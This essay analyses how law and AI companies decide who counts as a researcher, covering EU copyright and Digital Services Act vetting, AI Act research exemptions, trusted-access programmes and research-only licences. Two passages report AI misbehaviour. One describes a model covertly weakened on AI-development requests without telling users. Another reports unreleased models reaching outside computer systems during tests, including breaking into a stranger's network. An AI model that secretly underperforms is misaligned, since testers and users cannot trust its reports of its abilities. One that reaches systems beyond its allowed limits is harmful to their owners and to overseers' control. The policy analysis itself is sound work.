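The LAION case is still undecided. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* covers the hearing on 3 September 2026 at the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for such disputes. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that downloading the picture made a copy, so the question is whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption isn't data mining, which needs large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example of data mining. LAION surely has the stronger argument, since it made the comparison billions of times. The German exceptions come from an EU directive, so the judges may have to send questions to the EU's Court of Justice first, which could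 take a long time. Their decision is due on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets researchers request data that the largest platforms and search engines keep private, to study risks such as the spread of illegal content. They must belong to a research organisation as the copyright directive defines it. They must also be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, show that they can keep the data secure, request only data the study needs, and promise to publish the results free of charge.

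The European Commission's detailed rules, a delegated act that took effect in October 2025, set up one online portal for applications and require platforms to describe the data they hold. A national regulator decides whether the researcher qualifies. The platform can't choose the researchers, but it can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would create a serious security problem or expose trade secrets. The regulator can end a researcher's access if they stop meeting the conditions.

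Under these rules, a professor is vetted for one project, such as a study of how a video site recommends clips to teenagers, and for the data named in her application. That makes it much harder to use the status for another purpose. Aleksandr Kogan, for example, would have had to tell a regulator that a political consultancy was paying him to collect Facebook profiles. He could have lied, but a false answer about funding is far easier to prove than a bad motive.

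The rules are slower and more expensive to run than a copyright exception, which nobody has to apply for. They also exclude people who work alone. Researchers at other non-profit bodies have a separate route, but it gives access only to data that is already public.

### New York's exemption for universities

The RAISE Act, New York's law on the most powerful AI models, had a much shorter exemption when the state legislature passed it in June 2025. Accredited colleges and universities did not count as large developers "to the extent" that they were engaging in academic research. That wording made the exemption depend on what an institution was doing as well as its status, so a university that trained a model and then sold access to it could not have relied on its accreditation to exempt the sales.

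The bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. Few universities could afford that alone, so the exemption would have mattered mostly for joint projects with companies.

A company could try to use such a project to avoid the bill's duties, by paying a university to train a model and then buying it. But whoever acquired all the intellectual property in a model became the large developer and took on the duties. This rule would not have applied if the university sold an exclusive licence but kept ownership. The duties might then have fallen on the university, because selling licences is hard to describe as academic research.

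Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite much of it. A university or buyer would need to check the amended text before relying on either provision.

### Vetted access to dangerous abilities

AI companies consider a user's status for a different reason. A model that can find software flaws helps both people who repair them and people who exploit them, often with the same answer, so the company wants to know who is asking.

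In June 2026 Anthropic launched one model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but separate AI systems checked requests and passed any that appeared to concern cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions, but a biologist would have met the restriction constantly, because it caught most requests about biology. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic gave it to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that defend important software. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic had recently expanded the group by about 150 organisations.

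Anthropic planned separate access for biologists, who would get the biology and chemistry answers but still face the cybersecurity restrictions. This is better than a general category of trusted researcher, because experience with viruses is no evidence that someone can be trusted with hacking tools. The company also keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, which lets it check what people do after it has approved them.

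The arrangement has lasted. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the same split in September's versions, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations can get the current version through verification programmes. Security teams can also apply for fuller cybersecurity abilities on several of the company's other models. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, a blogger's account of applying, describes cybersecurity and life sciences programmes that were open to vetted individuals as well as organisations.

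Liu had also enrolled in OpenAI's similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. When OpenAI launched it in February 2026, individuals could apply by verifying their identity. Neither company asks for non-profit status. The typical member is probably a business's security team, which the European definition would exclude.

| Test | Who qualifies | What else it requires | Who decides, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
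| EU copyright directive | Universities, non-profit research bodies, bodies with a public-interest mission | No controlling company gets the results first | A court, if someone sues |
| Digital Services Act | Researchers at those organisations | Independence, disclosed funding, secure data, free publication | A national regulator, before access |
| New York's bill of June 2025 | Accredited colleges and universities | Academic research | The state, if it brings a case |
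| Anthropic and OpenAI | Vetted organisations and some individuals | Work in an approved field | The company, before access |

The weak point of the last arrangement is that the company controls access. Applicants have no regulator to turn to, and they can lose access through no fault of their own. Anthropic temporarily suspended both of its new models after the June launch, and export controls also applied to Mythos 5.

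### The dispute over AI researchers in June 2026

Anthropic's programmes covered security and biology but not research on AI itself. That became a problem within hours of Fable 5's release, when readers of its 319-page system card, which describes the model's safety tests, found a paragraph about requests "targeting frontier LLM development". These included requests for help building pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and AI chips. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Fable would answer such requests, but Anthropic had deliberately made it worse at them and would not tell the user.

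The critics included people who usually agree with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the company "anti-science". Will Brown, of the AI firm Prime Intellect, told Wired that Anthropic seemed to trust nobody else to do AI research (quoted in The Next Web, 2026). Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, suggested that it would hinder people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

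The wording was narrower than most of this criticism suggested and didn't mention researchers as a group. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback* gives Anthropic's estimate that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than one organisation in 1,000. A cancer laboratory that trains a small model on scans is not obviously doing anything on the list. Anthropic's commercial terms already barred any customer from using its models to build competing products or train competing AI models. Like the hidden limit, those terms applied according to what customers were doing.

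Still, the critics had a point about how far the limit reached in practice. The research firm SemiAnalysis said that Fable was doing worse on the firm's GPU inference work (running finished models efficiently), whereas the examples in the system card are about building models. Jeremy Howard, who leads the non-profit Fast AI, observed that Anthropic allowed itself to use its best model for the work it was hindering elsewhere. So although the limit applied to an activity, one company was exempt from it.

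Secrecy damaged research more than a refusal would have. Suppose a tester wanted to measure how well Fable could design a system for training large models, a question safety researchers care about. Because nothing in the conversation would have shown that the answers were weakened, she would have recorded them as the model's real ability and published a figure that was too low.

Anthropic apologised within two days and now visibly sends flagged requests to the weaker model. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that invisible safeguards can be narrower because people can't probe them. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, though Willison would have preferred the company to drop it.

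### Outsiders, and borrowed credentials

People without credentials do a lot of useful testing. Reid Southen, a film illustrator, found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of frames from famous films, sometimes in response to very short prompts. He and the psychologist Gary Marcus published the results in January 2024. Midjourney banned Southen's account while he was investigating, and then banned the new accounts he opened to continue. He had no affiliation with a university or research institute, so he wouldn't have qualified for AlphaFold 3 or as a vetted researcher under the Digital Services Act.

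Status tests also admit work they shouldn't, such as the Zurich team's deception of Reddit users and Merck's marketing trial. Credentials are useful evidence that someone has training and something to lose, but they didn't prevent the harm in those cases.

Companies can also benefit from a research status they don't have by hiring a professor, as the consultancy did with Kogan, or by funding a non-profit and using what it publishes, as Stability AI did with LAION. Funding a non-profit in this way is legal and often good for science, since LAION's dataset was open to academics who could never have built one. A rule against company funding would stop a lot of ordinary research. Requiring researchers to disclose their funding, as the Digital Services Act does, is less restrictive and at least lets the regulator know whom to ask about.

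### Judging the conduct instead

Computer security faced this question long before AI companies did. Breaking into a computer without permission is a federal crime in the United States, and searching for security flaws can look very similar. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. It defined this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a manner "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public", and using the findings primarily to make that kind of device or service safer.

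The definition does not mention employers or degrees. The department said, for example, that finding flaws in order to extort money from the owners is not good faith, even if the person calls it research. Prosecutors can establish most of the relevant facts from what the person did, such as whether they copied customers' data, whom they told and what they asked for in return.

Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed something similar for people who test AI models. They asked developers to promise not to sue testers who act in good faith and follow the developer's rules for reporting problems, and to protect those testers from losing their accounts, as Southen did. To stop companies from favouring friendly researchers, they suggested that universities or other independent bodies could approve testers, or that companies could offer a proper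 appeal to people they had banned. More than 350 researchers, journalists and others signed a letter in support.

Companies have taken up only part of this. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI widened the legal protection it offers to cover research on its models' vulnerabilities and "academic model safety research". The word "academic" brings back a test of status, so a tester like Southen might still wonder whether he is included. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for reporting security flaws, published a standard promise that AI developers can choose to adopt, agreeing to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it. Most testers would find a promise not to close their accounts more useful than a promise not to sue.

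The Justice Department's wording produces sensible results when applied to AI. The spare-time tester would qualify if he shared any nerve agent instructions only with the developer, while a professor who posted them online would not. The Zurich team would have had trouble showing that they had designed their deception to avoid any harm, and Yannic Kilcher, who ran bots on 4chan, would surely not qualify.

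But the word "solely" raises the same question that divided the judges over Meril's heart valves. Under a strict reading, a consultant who tests a model partly to win clients may not be covered, even if her work is excellent. The policy also guides only federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue and a state can still prosecute. And testers learn whether their conduct qualified only after they have finished, which may deter careful people more than reckless ones.

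Judging conduct afterwards is also too late for the most dangerous abilities. If Anthropic gave everyone Mythos and punished misuse later, one criminal could break into a hospital's systems before anybody read the logs. For models like that, it is reasonable to check identity and field of work beforehand, and a programme that lets individuals apply excludes few useful people by doing so. For ordinary testing of public models, where most answers are harmless and the company can read the traffic, a conduct rule excludes fewer useful people than an identity check.

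Like other safety rules, a requirement to vet researchers would not protect a developer's market, because a drug company could use AlphaFold 3 honestly, harm nobody and still compete with the developer.

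## When does the law say a model has left research?

Exemptions for research under the EU's AI Act depend on a model's purpose and whether anybody has released it or put it to use, so researchers don't need a university post to claim one. The exemptions matter only for AI that the Act would otherwise regulate. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It also sets detailed duties for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or marking exams, and for general-purpose models like the ones behind chatbots. Most other AI systems face few duties or none.

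The duties for high-risk systems would be heavy for a small laboratory. They fall mainly on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system and releases it or starts using it under their own name. A provider must manage the system's risks and keep records throughout its life, and fines can reach €15 million. In 2026 lawmakers postponed these rules to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A medical research project that begins now may well finish after the rules take effect.

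### The two exemptions and what ends them

Article 2(6) exempts a system or model "specifically developed" and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. This exemption has no time limit and includes the model's output. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development only until the system or model reaches the market or goes into service. A company that plans to sell the result can rely on Article 2(8), but not for testing in real-world conditions.

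Three legal terms therefore decide most cases.

- Placing on the market means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time. The supply has to be part of a commercial activity, but it can be free.
- Putting into service means supplying a system for its first use, for its intended purpose. The user can be a customer or the developer itself. A hospital does this when it begins diagnosing patients with a system it built.
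- Testing in real-world conditions means trying a system out for its intended purpose, temporarily, outside a laboratory or simulation. It requires a plan and, normally, the consent of the people involved.

*Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) applies these terms to invented cases, most of them medical.

| What happens | Exempt as scientific research? | Why |
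|---|---|---|
| A university builds a system to analyse cancer images and uses it only in its laboratory | Yes | Research was the only purpose throughout |
| A hospital's research unit builds a lung cancer system and starts using it on patients | No | Patient care is a second purpose |
| A university buys a company's lung cancer system and uses it only for research | No | The company didn't build it for research |
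| Developers start on a melanoma detector for patients, change their minds, and finish and use it purely for research | Unclear | The original purpose was medical |

The third answer follows from the words "specifically developed". Recital 25, one of the numbered paragraphs at the front of the Act that explain its aims and guide judges without binding them, also supports it. According to the text in the AI Act Explorer, any other system that researchers use "should remain subject" to the Act. This is nearly the reverse of the European patent rule, which lets a physicist test a rival's patented microscope for faults. A university that tests a company's diagnostic software for faults is not exempt under Article 2(6), because the company built the software to sell. Somebody who builds a model purely to understand how fruit flies walk is exempt.

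In most cases this places few duties on the university, because the company that made the software carries most of them. The legal risk could be greater with a banned system, because the bans cover use as well as sale. Alina Wernick and Kristof Meding, of the University of Tübingen, warn in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that studying a banned system built elsewhere could make a researcher liable, even in-house. The risk is the same for a psychologist who wants to show that the system doesn't work.

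The melanoma case is unclear because the law, read literally, would regulate the detector as though the developers had used it on patients, even if they never do. Meszaros and colleagues agree that this helps nobody, but they don't think the text clearly allows the sensible answer.

### The recorder in the hospital room

The hardest case Meszaros and colleagues consider is a device that records what doctors and patients say in a hospital room and sends it to the developer's laboratory, where a model makes predictions. No doctor sees the predictions, so nobody's treatment changes. They think this may still be testing in real-world conditions, because the legal definition depends on the system's intended purpose. If the system is meant to help with diagnosis, running it on live consultations tests it for that purpose, and the developer needs prior approval, patients' consent and an end date.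 If the developer is only checking the hardware, or whether the system copes with background noise, the work may still count as development.

An outsider could usually tell these apart by what the laboratory measures. A developer that scores the model's predictions against the doctors' diagnoses is testing diagnosis. A hospital whose staff sort referrals themselves, and later run a model on stored copies to count its errors, has a good claim to be working in the laboratory. Oddly, the hospital might need approval if the software silently scored each referral as it arrived, even though patients would notice no difference.

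Meszaros and colleagues also describe ways of disguising a real-world test. A company could split a diagnostic product into three models, submit the one that prepares the images for an approved hospital trial, and claim that the two that make the diagnosis are still in the laboratory, though they benefit from the same trial. It could run a "simulation" and keep adding live data. Or a Belgian company could train a model at home and pay a firm in India to test it on patients there. Meszaros and colleagues think such tricks would probably fail, since the Act covers any system that affects people in the EU. That is a good answer to the first two, but the Act probably wouldn't protect the Indian patients, whatever happened when the company brought the product home.

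### Publishing a model can end the exemption

Machine-learning researchers often publish a model with the paper about it, and the main conferences encourage them to. Other scientists need the model to check the results. Wernick and Meding argue that publishing the model may end both exemptions. Article 2(6) mentions putting a system into service but not placing it on the market, and Article 2(8) stops applying when the system reaches the market. A free download on Hugging Face can count as supply. So a scientist who builds a tool that ranks job applicants, in order to study bias, and then posts it with her paper could take on the duties of a company that sells one.

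Meszaros and colleagues read Article 2(6) more generously. They treat a system placed on the market solely for research as exempt, which would protect the scientist as long as research really was the only purpose. The wording favours Wernick and Meding's reading, because Article 2(8) mentions both placing on the market and putting into service, while Article 2(6) mentions only putting into service.

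A scientist may also fall outside the AI Act because supply counts only if it is part of a commercial activity. According to the European Commission's guide to product rules, this depends on factors such as how regularly someone supplies the product and what they intend. Occasional supply by charities and hobbyists doesn't count. Wernick and Meding argue that the Act also protects fundamental rights and regulates public bodies, so judges should read "commercial" broadly enough to include professional work by a university. They may be right about a laboratory that releases a new model every few months with a company as partner, but a doctoral student who posts one model with one paper looks much more like a hobbyist.

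They also suggest publishing only the model's weights, since the high-risk duties apply to systems and weights alone aren't a complete system. This would help a bit, but a scientist who adds a demonstration page has probably built a system. They accept that regulators are unlikely to make universities a priority, but their worry that university lawyers will advise against publishing anyway seems realistic.

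Under the AI Act, an academic who lets others check her work may leave the development phase on the day her paper comes out, while a company that keeps its model secret can stay in that phase for years. Publication has the opposite effect in American policy on fundamental research, where scientists keep the exemption by sharing their results.

### "Research only" is not open source

A scientist who wants to publish could instead use the Act's exemptions for open-source AI. Systems under a free and open-source licence are largely exempt unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans or the transparency rules. Developers of open-source general-purpose models are excused from some of the paperwork but still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. These exemptions don't cover the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", meaning a risk of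 large-scale harm across the EU.

In guidelines published in 2025, the Commission took the view that a general-purpose model doesn't qualify as open source if its licence limits the purpose of use, as a research-only licence does. It accepts narrower restrictions if they are reasonable and aim to prevent uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights.

Research-only licences tend to mix the developer's interest in protecting its market with the interest in preventing harmful use, and the Commission has in effect separated the two. Mistral's research licence protects its market, so the company loses the open-source relief. A licence that let anyone sell the model but banned its use in, say, attacks on power stations could keep the relief. This division is sensible because the relief rewards sharing, and a developer that reserves the commercial rights hasn't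 fully shared its model.

Wernick and Meding suggest that researchers could reduce their risk by stating that a model is for scientific use only. But a university group that did this with a general-purpose model might lose the open-source relief, which was fairly certain, and have to rely on a less certain argument about the model's intended purpose.

### Could a company hide a product in its laboratory?

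Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, have the opposite worry. They study "avoision", conduct that follows the letter of a law while defeating its purpose, such as Japan's scientific whaling. Complying with the Act could cost as much as €400,000 per AI system, by one estimate they cite, which gives companies a reason to describe their work as something the Act doesn't cover. The scientific exemption doesn't clearly exclude commercial research.

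They suggest several things a company might do. It could claim the exemption and publish nothing, or publish results that only a company with its own hardware could use. It could use the promise of pure research to hire the best scientists and collect patents, then start making products once its rivals had gone. Or it could avoid checking whether research material "leaks" into its products. The last is the most plausible, because the same team often does both jobs and large companies struggle to keep track of where their data came from. The face-recognition models that lost Microsoft's non-commercial terms show how easily this happens.

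These are predictions, and Yew and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that there was little evidence yet of companies doing any of this in response to the Act. The Act also limits what a company can gain to extra time and secrecy before launch. Under Recital 25, the duties apply when a product comes out of the research, so a company that launches a high-risk system must account for its data, including whatever it gathered in the exempt phase.

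The two complaints are compatible. Article 2(6) depends on the developer's purpose, which only the developer really knows, so it does little to constrain a company with good lawyers. Both exemptions can end with a release, so they are hard on people whose work is worthless unless they release it.

### A definition, and some missing guidance

Neither exemption defines scientific research. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, proposes borrowing a definition from the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research much as Recital 25 does. There, scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot or full-sized plant.

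Pistillo, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, sorts AI projects into scientific and product-oriented by their scale and purpose. Training a small model with a deliberate fault to see whether safety training removes it would be scientific, as would studying a model's internals to learn how it computes its answers. Finding ways to make better use of a company's chips would be product-oriented. He admits that neither measure is perfect. The Large Hadron Collider is science on an enormous scale, and a general discovery about how models learn may soon end up in a product. Still, an engineer could apply this test to most projects without guessing anyone's intentions.

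Data protection law may get a definition of scientific research first. In November 2025 the Commission proposed one for the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which gives researchers more freedom to use personal data. Wyber (2026) sets out the text in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* Research would have to add to scientific knowledge or apply it in new ways, aim to benefit society's knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its field. Technological development and demonstration would count, and so would work that also serves a commercial interest.

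The two members leading the European Parliament's work disagree. Aura Salla wants to follow the OECD's definition of research and development, while Marina Kaljurand would drop the sentence on commercial interests and limit research to independent work in the public interest. Some members want the law to confirm that building and testing AI can be scientific research, and others want it to exclude AI development altogether. Wyber, writing for a group that represents researchers, universities and libraries, expects the outcome to influence other EU laws.

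If judges carried the Commission's definition over to the AI Act, the scientific exemption would become much broader. A company demonstrating a prototype might be doing scientific research in the privacy sense, yet Recital 25 treats product-oriented work separately. The exemption would then rely entirely on the words "sole purpose" to exclude products. Unlike the chemicals law, the Commission's definition also doesn't require the experiment to be contained. It was written to decide who may use personal data, so it may not suit decisions about testing dangerous models.

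Researchers have asked the European Commission to explain the AI Act's exemptions in the meantime. In its 2025 proposals, the Commission promised to work on this "with priority", especially for early drug research and medical devices. In January 2026 it said again that it would issue a range of guidance that year, according to Interoperable Europe's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act through clear guidance* (2026). It published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), and guidelines on transparency in July, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026). The guidance on research doesn't seem to have appeared by early December.

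### When the only users are the developer's own staff

Developers often use a model long before releasing it. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its public release, and a company could keep a model in-house permanently. Employees who use an unreleased model to write software or plan experiments have deployed it, even if they work in a research department.

Pistillo argues that the AI Act covers much of companies' internal use of AI, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's "own use in the Union". So when a company's engineers in Paris start using an internal coding assistant, the Article 2(8) exemption no longer applies. The Article 2(6) exemption applies only if the company built the assistant purely for science, and an assistant that helps build a commercial model would not meet that condition.

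It is harder to say when a general-purpose model has left research. The EU AI Act regulates these models once they reach the market and excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before then. Pistillo argues that, under Recital 97, a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Staff nearly always use a model through such a system, because a bare model can't open files or run code.

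The argument is clever but not very secure. It depends on a recital that also exempts purely internal processes from the duties, provided they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company would surely call its coding assistant an internal process. A regulator could answer that the assistant is essential to the product because it writes the code. If the engineers are in San Francisco, nobody is using the system "in the Union", so the regulator would have to show that its output is used there. Pistillo himself calls the question open.

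The Act's code of practice for general-purpose models goes further than the Act's wording. Companies can sign the code to show how they comply with the Act. Those that accept its safety chapter agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to continue developing, releasing or using the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must also report how they have used a model to develop, supervise or evaluate other models. The code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk. But signing the code doesn't settle whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company, so a signatory could argue that it has no obligations for such a model.

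California avoided that argument by explicitly covering internal use in SB 53, in force since January 2026. The largest developers must assess and manage the catastrophic risks of using their frontier models internally. They must also publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model no later than its release. Giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days. Neither state requires a regulator to approve a model before its release.

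OpenAI distinguishes more stages than any of these laws. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company separates research, use by staff and release, and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. It has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough. Its most advanced training runs have no live internet access during the research stage.

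This is close to a good test of when a model leaves research. The review depends on whether staff have access, which the company can't easily relabel. It also treats staff use as a real change, even though no customer is involved. The drawback is that OpenAI wrote the rules, carries out the reviews and can change both.

### Research that gets out of the laboratory

In 2026, several AI companies' models affected real outside computer systems during the companies' tests. The exemption for testing is based on the assumption that this won't happen, because it separates laboratory work from trials in the outside world.

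The EU's AI Office, which has had powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August, sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026, citing Euronews). In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). By 6 December it was assessing the replies, and it could open formal investigations that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

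Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The disagreement is understandable because Article 2(8) excludes real-world testing from the research exemption, but the Act defines that testing as trying a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and nobody intended these models to access outside systems. On a literal reading, a hospital loses the exemption by running a carefully planned six-month trial with consenting patients, but a company keeps it when its unreleased model accidentally breaks into a stranger's network.

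The company's position is weaker if it had already released the model, because the exemption for development ends at release. It is also weaker if the company signed the code of practice and later releases the model, because the code's duties also cover development. Article 2(8) doesn't exempt anyone from other laws, so the owner of the network could still rely on those. But none of this helps much with a model that a company may never release, which could well be its most capable.

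The chemicals law suggests a way to fix the AI Act's exemption for testing. That law's "controlled conditions" require procedures that limit the exposure of people and the environment, and Pistillo thinks containment may be part of the reason scientific research gets lighter rules. If the AI Act's exemption had the same condition, a developer would have to show how it had isolated the model, who could reach it and how quickly someone could shut it down. A company that had left a test machine connected to the internet would not qualify. A regulator could check those things before or after an accident, and the developer's intentions would hardly matter. If a model escaped even though the company had taken proper precautions, the company might deserve some leniency, as a chemist would after a spill.

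## Would a court enforce a research-only term?

A regulator can fine a company that breaks the AI Act, but a developer has to sue, or at least threaten to, when somebody breaks its research-only licence. Suppose the start-up that gives 200 customers a free tax assistant built it on a model released only for research. The developer would first need either a right in the weights, normally copyright, or a contract that the start-up had accepted. It would then have to prove that the free service broke the terms, and persuade a judge to order a useful remedy, such as payment or an end to the service.

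Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that developers would struggle at most of these steps. When they published, developers had suspended some users' accounts, but none had asked a court for damages or an injunction over its terms. They therefore draw on cases about software, song lyrics and social media posts.

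### Copyright in a list of numbers

Copyright would be the developer's strongest claim because it applies to anyone who copies the weights, including people who never agreed to the licence. But US copyright requires a human author, and although developers choose the training data and the method, an automated process sets the billions of weights. The US Copyright Office compares a person who prompts an image generator to a client instructing an artist, since the machine decides how to carry out the instructions. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning may apply to people who train models. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output.

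Developers have a decent reply based on ordinary software. Copying a program's machine code infringes copyright even though people can't read it, and downloading a model also copies a whole file. Henderson and Lemley answer that machine code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. A developer could instead claim that the weights store creative works it owns, but that would be awkward in court because authors who are suing AI companies make much the same claim about their own books. The small program that runs a model probably does qualify for copyright, but users can easily switch to another.

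The argument that copyright does not protect model weights is persuasive. Chae and colleagues also thought protection unlikely when they reviewed the question in 2026, though no judge had settled it by then. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes the use of open-source licences for weights as under "active debate". Scholars have raised similar doubts about copyright in weights under Canadian law and under EU law, which matters to European developers such as Mistral and Black Forest Labs.

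The usual way of enforcing an open licence depends on copyright. The owner of a copyrighted program lets everyone copy it on certain conditions, and anyone who breaks them loses that permission and becomes an infringer. If nobody owns copyright in the weights, users never needed permission to copy them, so the conditions can't be enforced this way.

### Who clicked "accept"?

The developer's other option is to sue for breach of contract. American judges generally enforce online terms if the user had to click to accept them, but not if the terms were only posted on the site. People who download Llama or Stable Diffusion from the official pages have to click to accept the terms. If the start-up got its model that way, it has a contract with the developer.

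Contracts bind only the people who make them, however, and users often upload their own copies of a model with the terms changed or missing. Someone who downloads such a copy has no agreement with the developer. Henderson and Lemley also found that Stability AI itself ran a web page where people could use its image generator without seeing a link to any terms.

Before Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in 2023, the company had approved applicants one by one under a research licence, so it had a contract with each of them. Whoever leaked the weights presumably broke their contract, but people who downloaded the leaked copy had made no promise to Meta. To stop them using it commercially, Meta would have needed copyright or perhaps trade secret law, which is hard to rely on once a file is circulating freely.

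Other American laws don't help enforce a research-only term. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that people with lawful access to a computer system don't commit hacking just by using that access for a forbidden purpose. The Copyright Office also thinks that getting round a model's safeguards, or removing them by fine-tuning, does not break the law against bypassing digital locks.

### Copyright under another name

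Even a start-up that clicked "accept" would have a defence, called preemption. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims, including some contract claims, that are equivalent to copyright claims. Preemption can apply to material that copyright doesn't protect, because Congress meant to leave that material free for everyone.

American courts disagree about how far copyright law preempts contract terms. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), the Seventh Circuit upheld a term in packaged software that banned commercial use of a database, reasoning that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the parties to it. In 2022 the Second Circuit ruled against Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, in its suit accusing Google of copying the transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics and relied on its terms of service, but the judges found its claim preempted because they thought it was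 really trying to control copying.

Judge Alsup went further in 2024, in a case the social media company X had brought against Bright Data, a firm that collected and sold public posts. X didn't own its users' posts, and Alsup wrote that X's claims would "entrench its own private copyright system". He distinguished mass online terms, which nobody negotiates, from a contract that two businesses have bargained over.

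Non-commercial terms fall somewhere in the middle. A licence that is free for researchers but charges businesses resembles an ordinary promise to pay, which judges usually uphold. Henderson and Lemley think that courts following ProCD would almost certainly reject a preemption defence based on the Copyright Act's express wording. Alsup's approach is less favourable to developers, because he counted X's wish for payment against it. Henderson and Lemley add that a company wanting money could charge for its model, whereas a non-commercial term shuts out competitors at any price. That criticism doesn't apply to Mistral or Black Forest Labs, which sell licences to businesses, but it is fairer to make of a developer that offers no commercial licence.

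Courts are more likely to enforce terms against harmful use. A ban on impersonating real people, for example, protects privacy and reputation, which are outside the scope of copyright. Henderson and Lemley think such terms should survive unless a company is using them as cover for a commercial restriction. It is hard to judge whether a bare "research only" clause serves that purpose, because it doesn't specify which interest it protects.

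Henderson and Lemley's conclusions are less sweeping than their title, since they accept that some terms may hold where the user actually agreed to them, especially in the Seventh Circuit. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025), which describes a collection of training data chosen to avoid legal trouble, warns that a website could still sue an AI company for breach of contract even if copyright law allowed the company to train on the site's text. If that is right, AI companies' own terms may be easier to enforce than Henderson and Lemley expect.

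### A photograph on a broadcaster's website

Judges have more experience with non-commercial terms than with research-only ones, because people have used non-commercial terms for photographs and teaching materials for years. In 2012 the German public broadcaster Deutschlandradio illustrated an online article with a photograph from Flickr. The photographer had posted it under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence, and he sued.

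The regional court in Cologne ruled in his favour in March 2014, holding that "non-commercial" meant purely private use. On that reading, a university laboratory would break almost any non-commercial licence. IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law, pointed out that the licence has its own definition of the term, which doesn't mention private use.

The appeal court rejected the private-use reading that October. In OLG Köln (2014), the judges held that the licence depends on the particular use, not the type of user, so Deutschlandradio couldn't win just by being a public body. They found no clear answer in the licence, a Creative Commons brochure or the likely motives of people who choose such licences. The website wasn't strictly free, for example, because the German public pays for the broadcaster through a compulsory fee. German law resolves unclear standard terms against the person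 who imposed them, here the photographer, so Deutschlandradio could use the picture at least as long as it gained no direct financial advantage.

The photographer still won, on a point he hadn't raised. Deutschlandradio had cropped his name out of the corner of the picture, though it printed his name below. The licence also required users to leave existing copyright notices intact, and it ended automatically if they broke its terms. The judges banned the broadcaster from publishing the cropped picture, with a fine of up to €250,000 if it did so again.

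The photographer asked for €310, but the judges awarded him nothing for the picture. They valued its non-commercial use at zero because he gave it away for such use. German courts usually double the fee when a user leaves out the photographer's name, but here the fee was zero, so doubling it added nothing. He recovered only €482.13 of his lawyer's costs for the warning letter.

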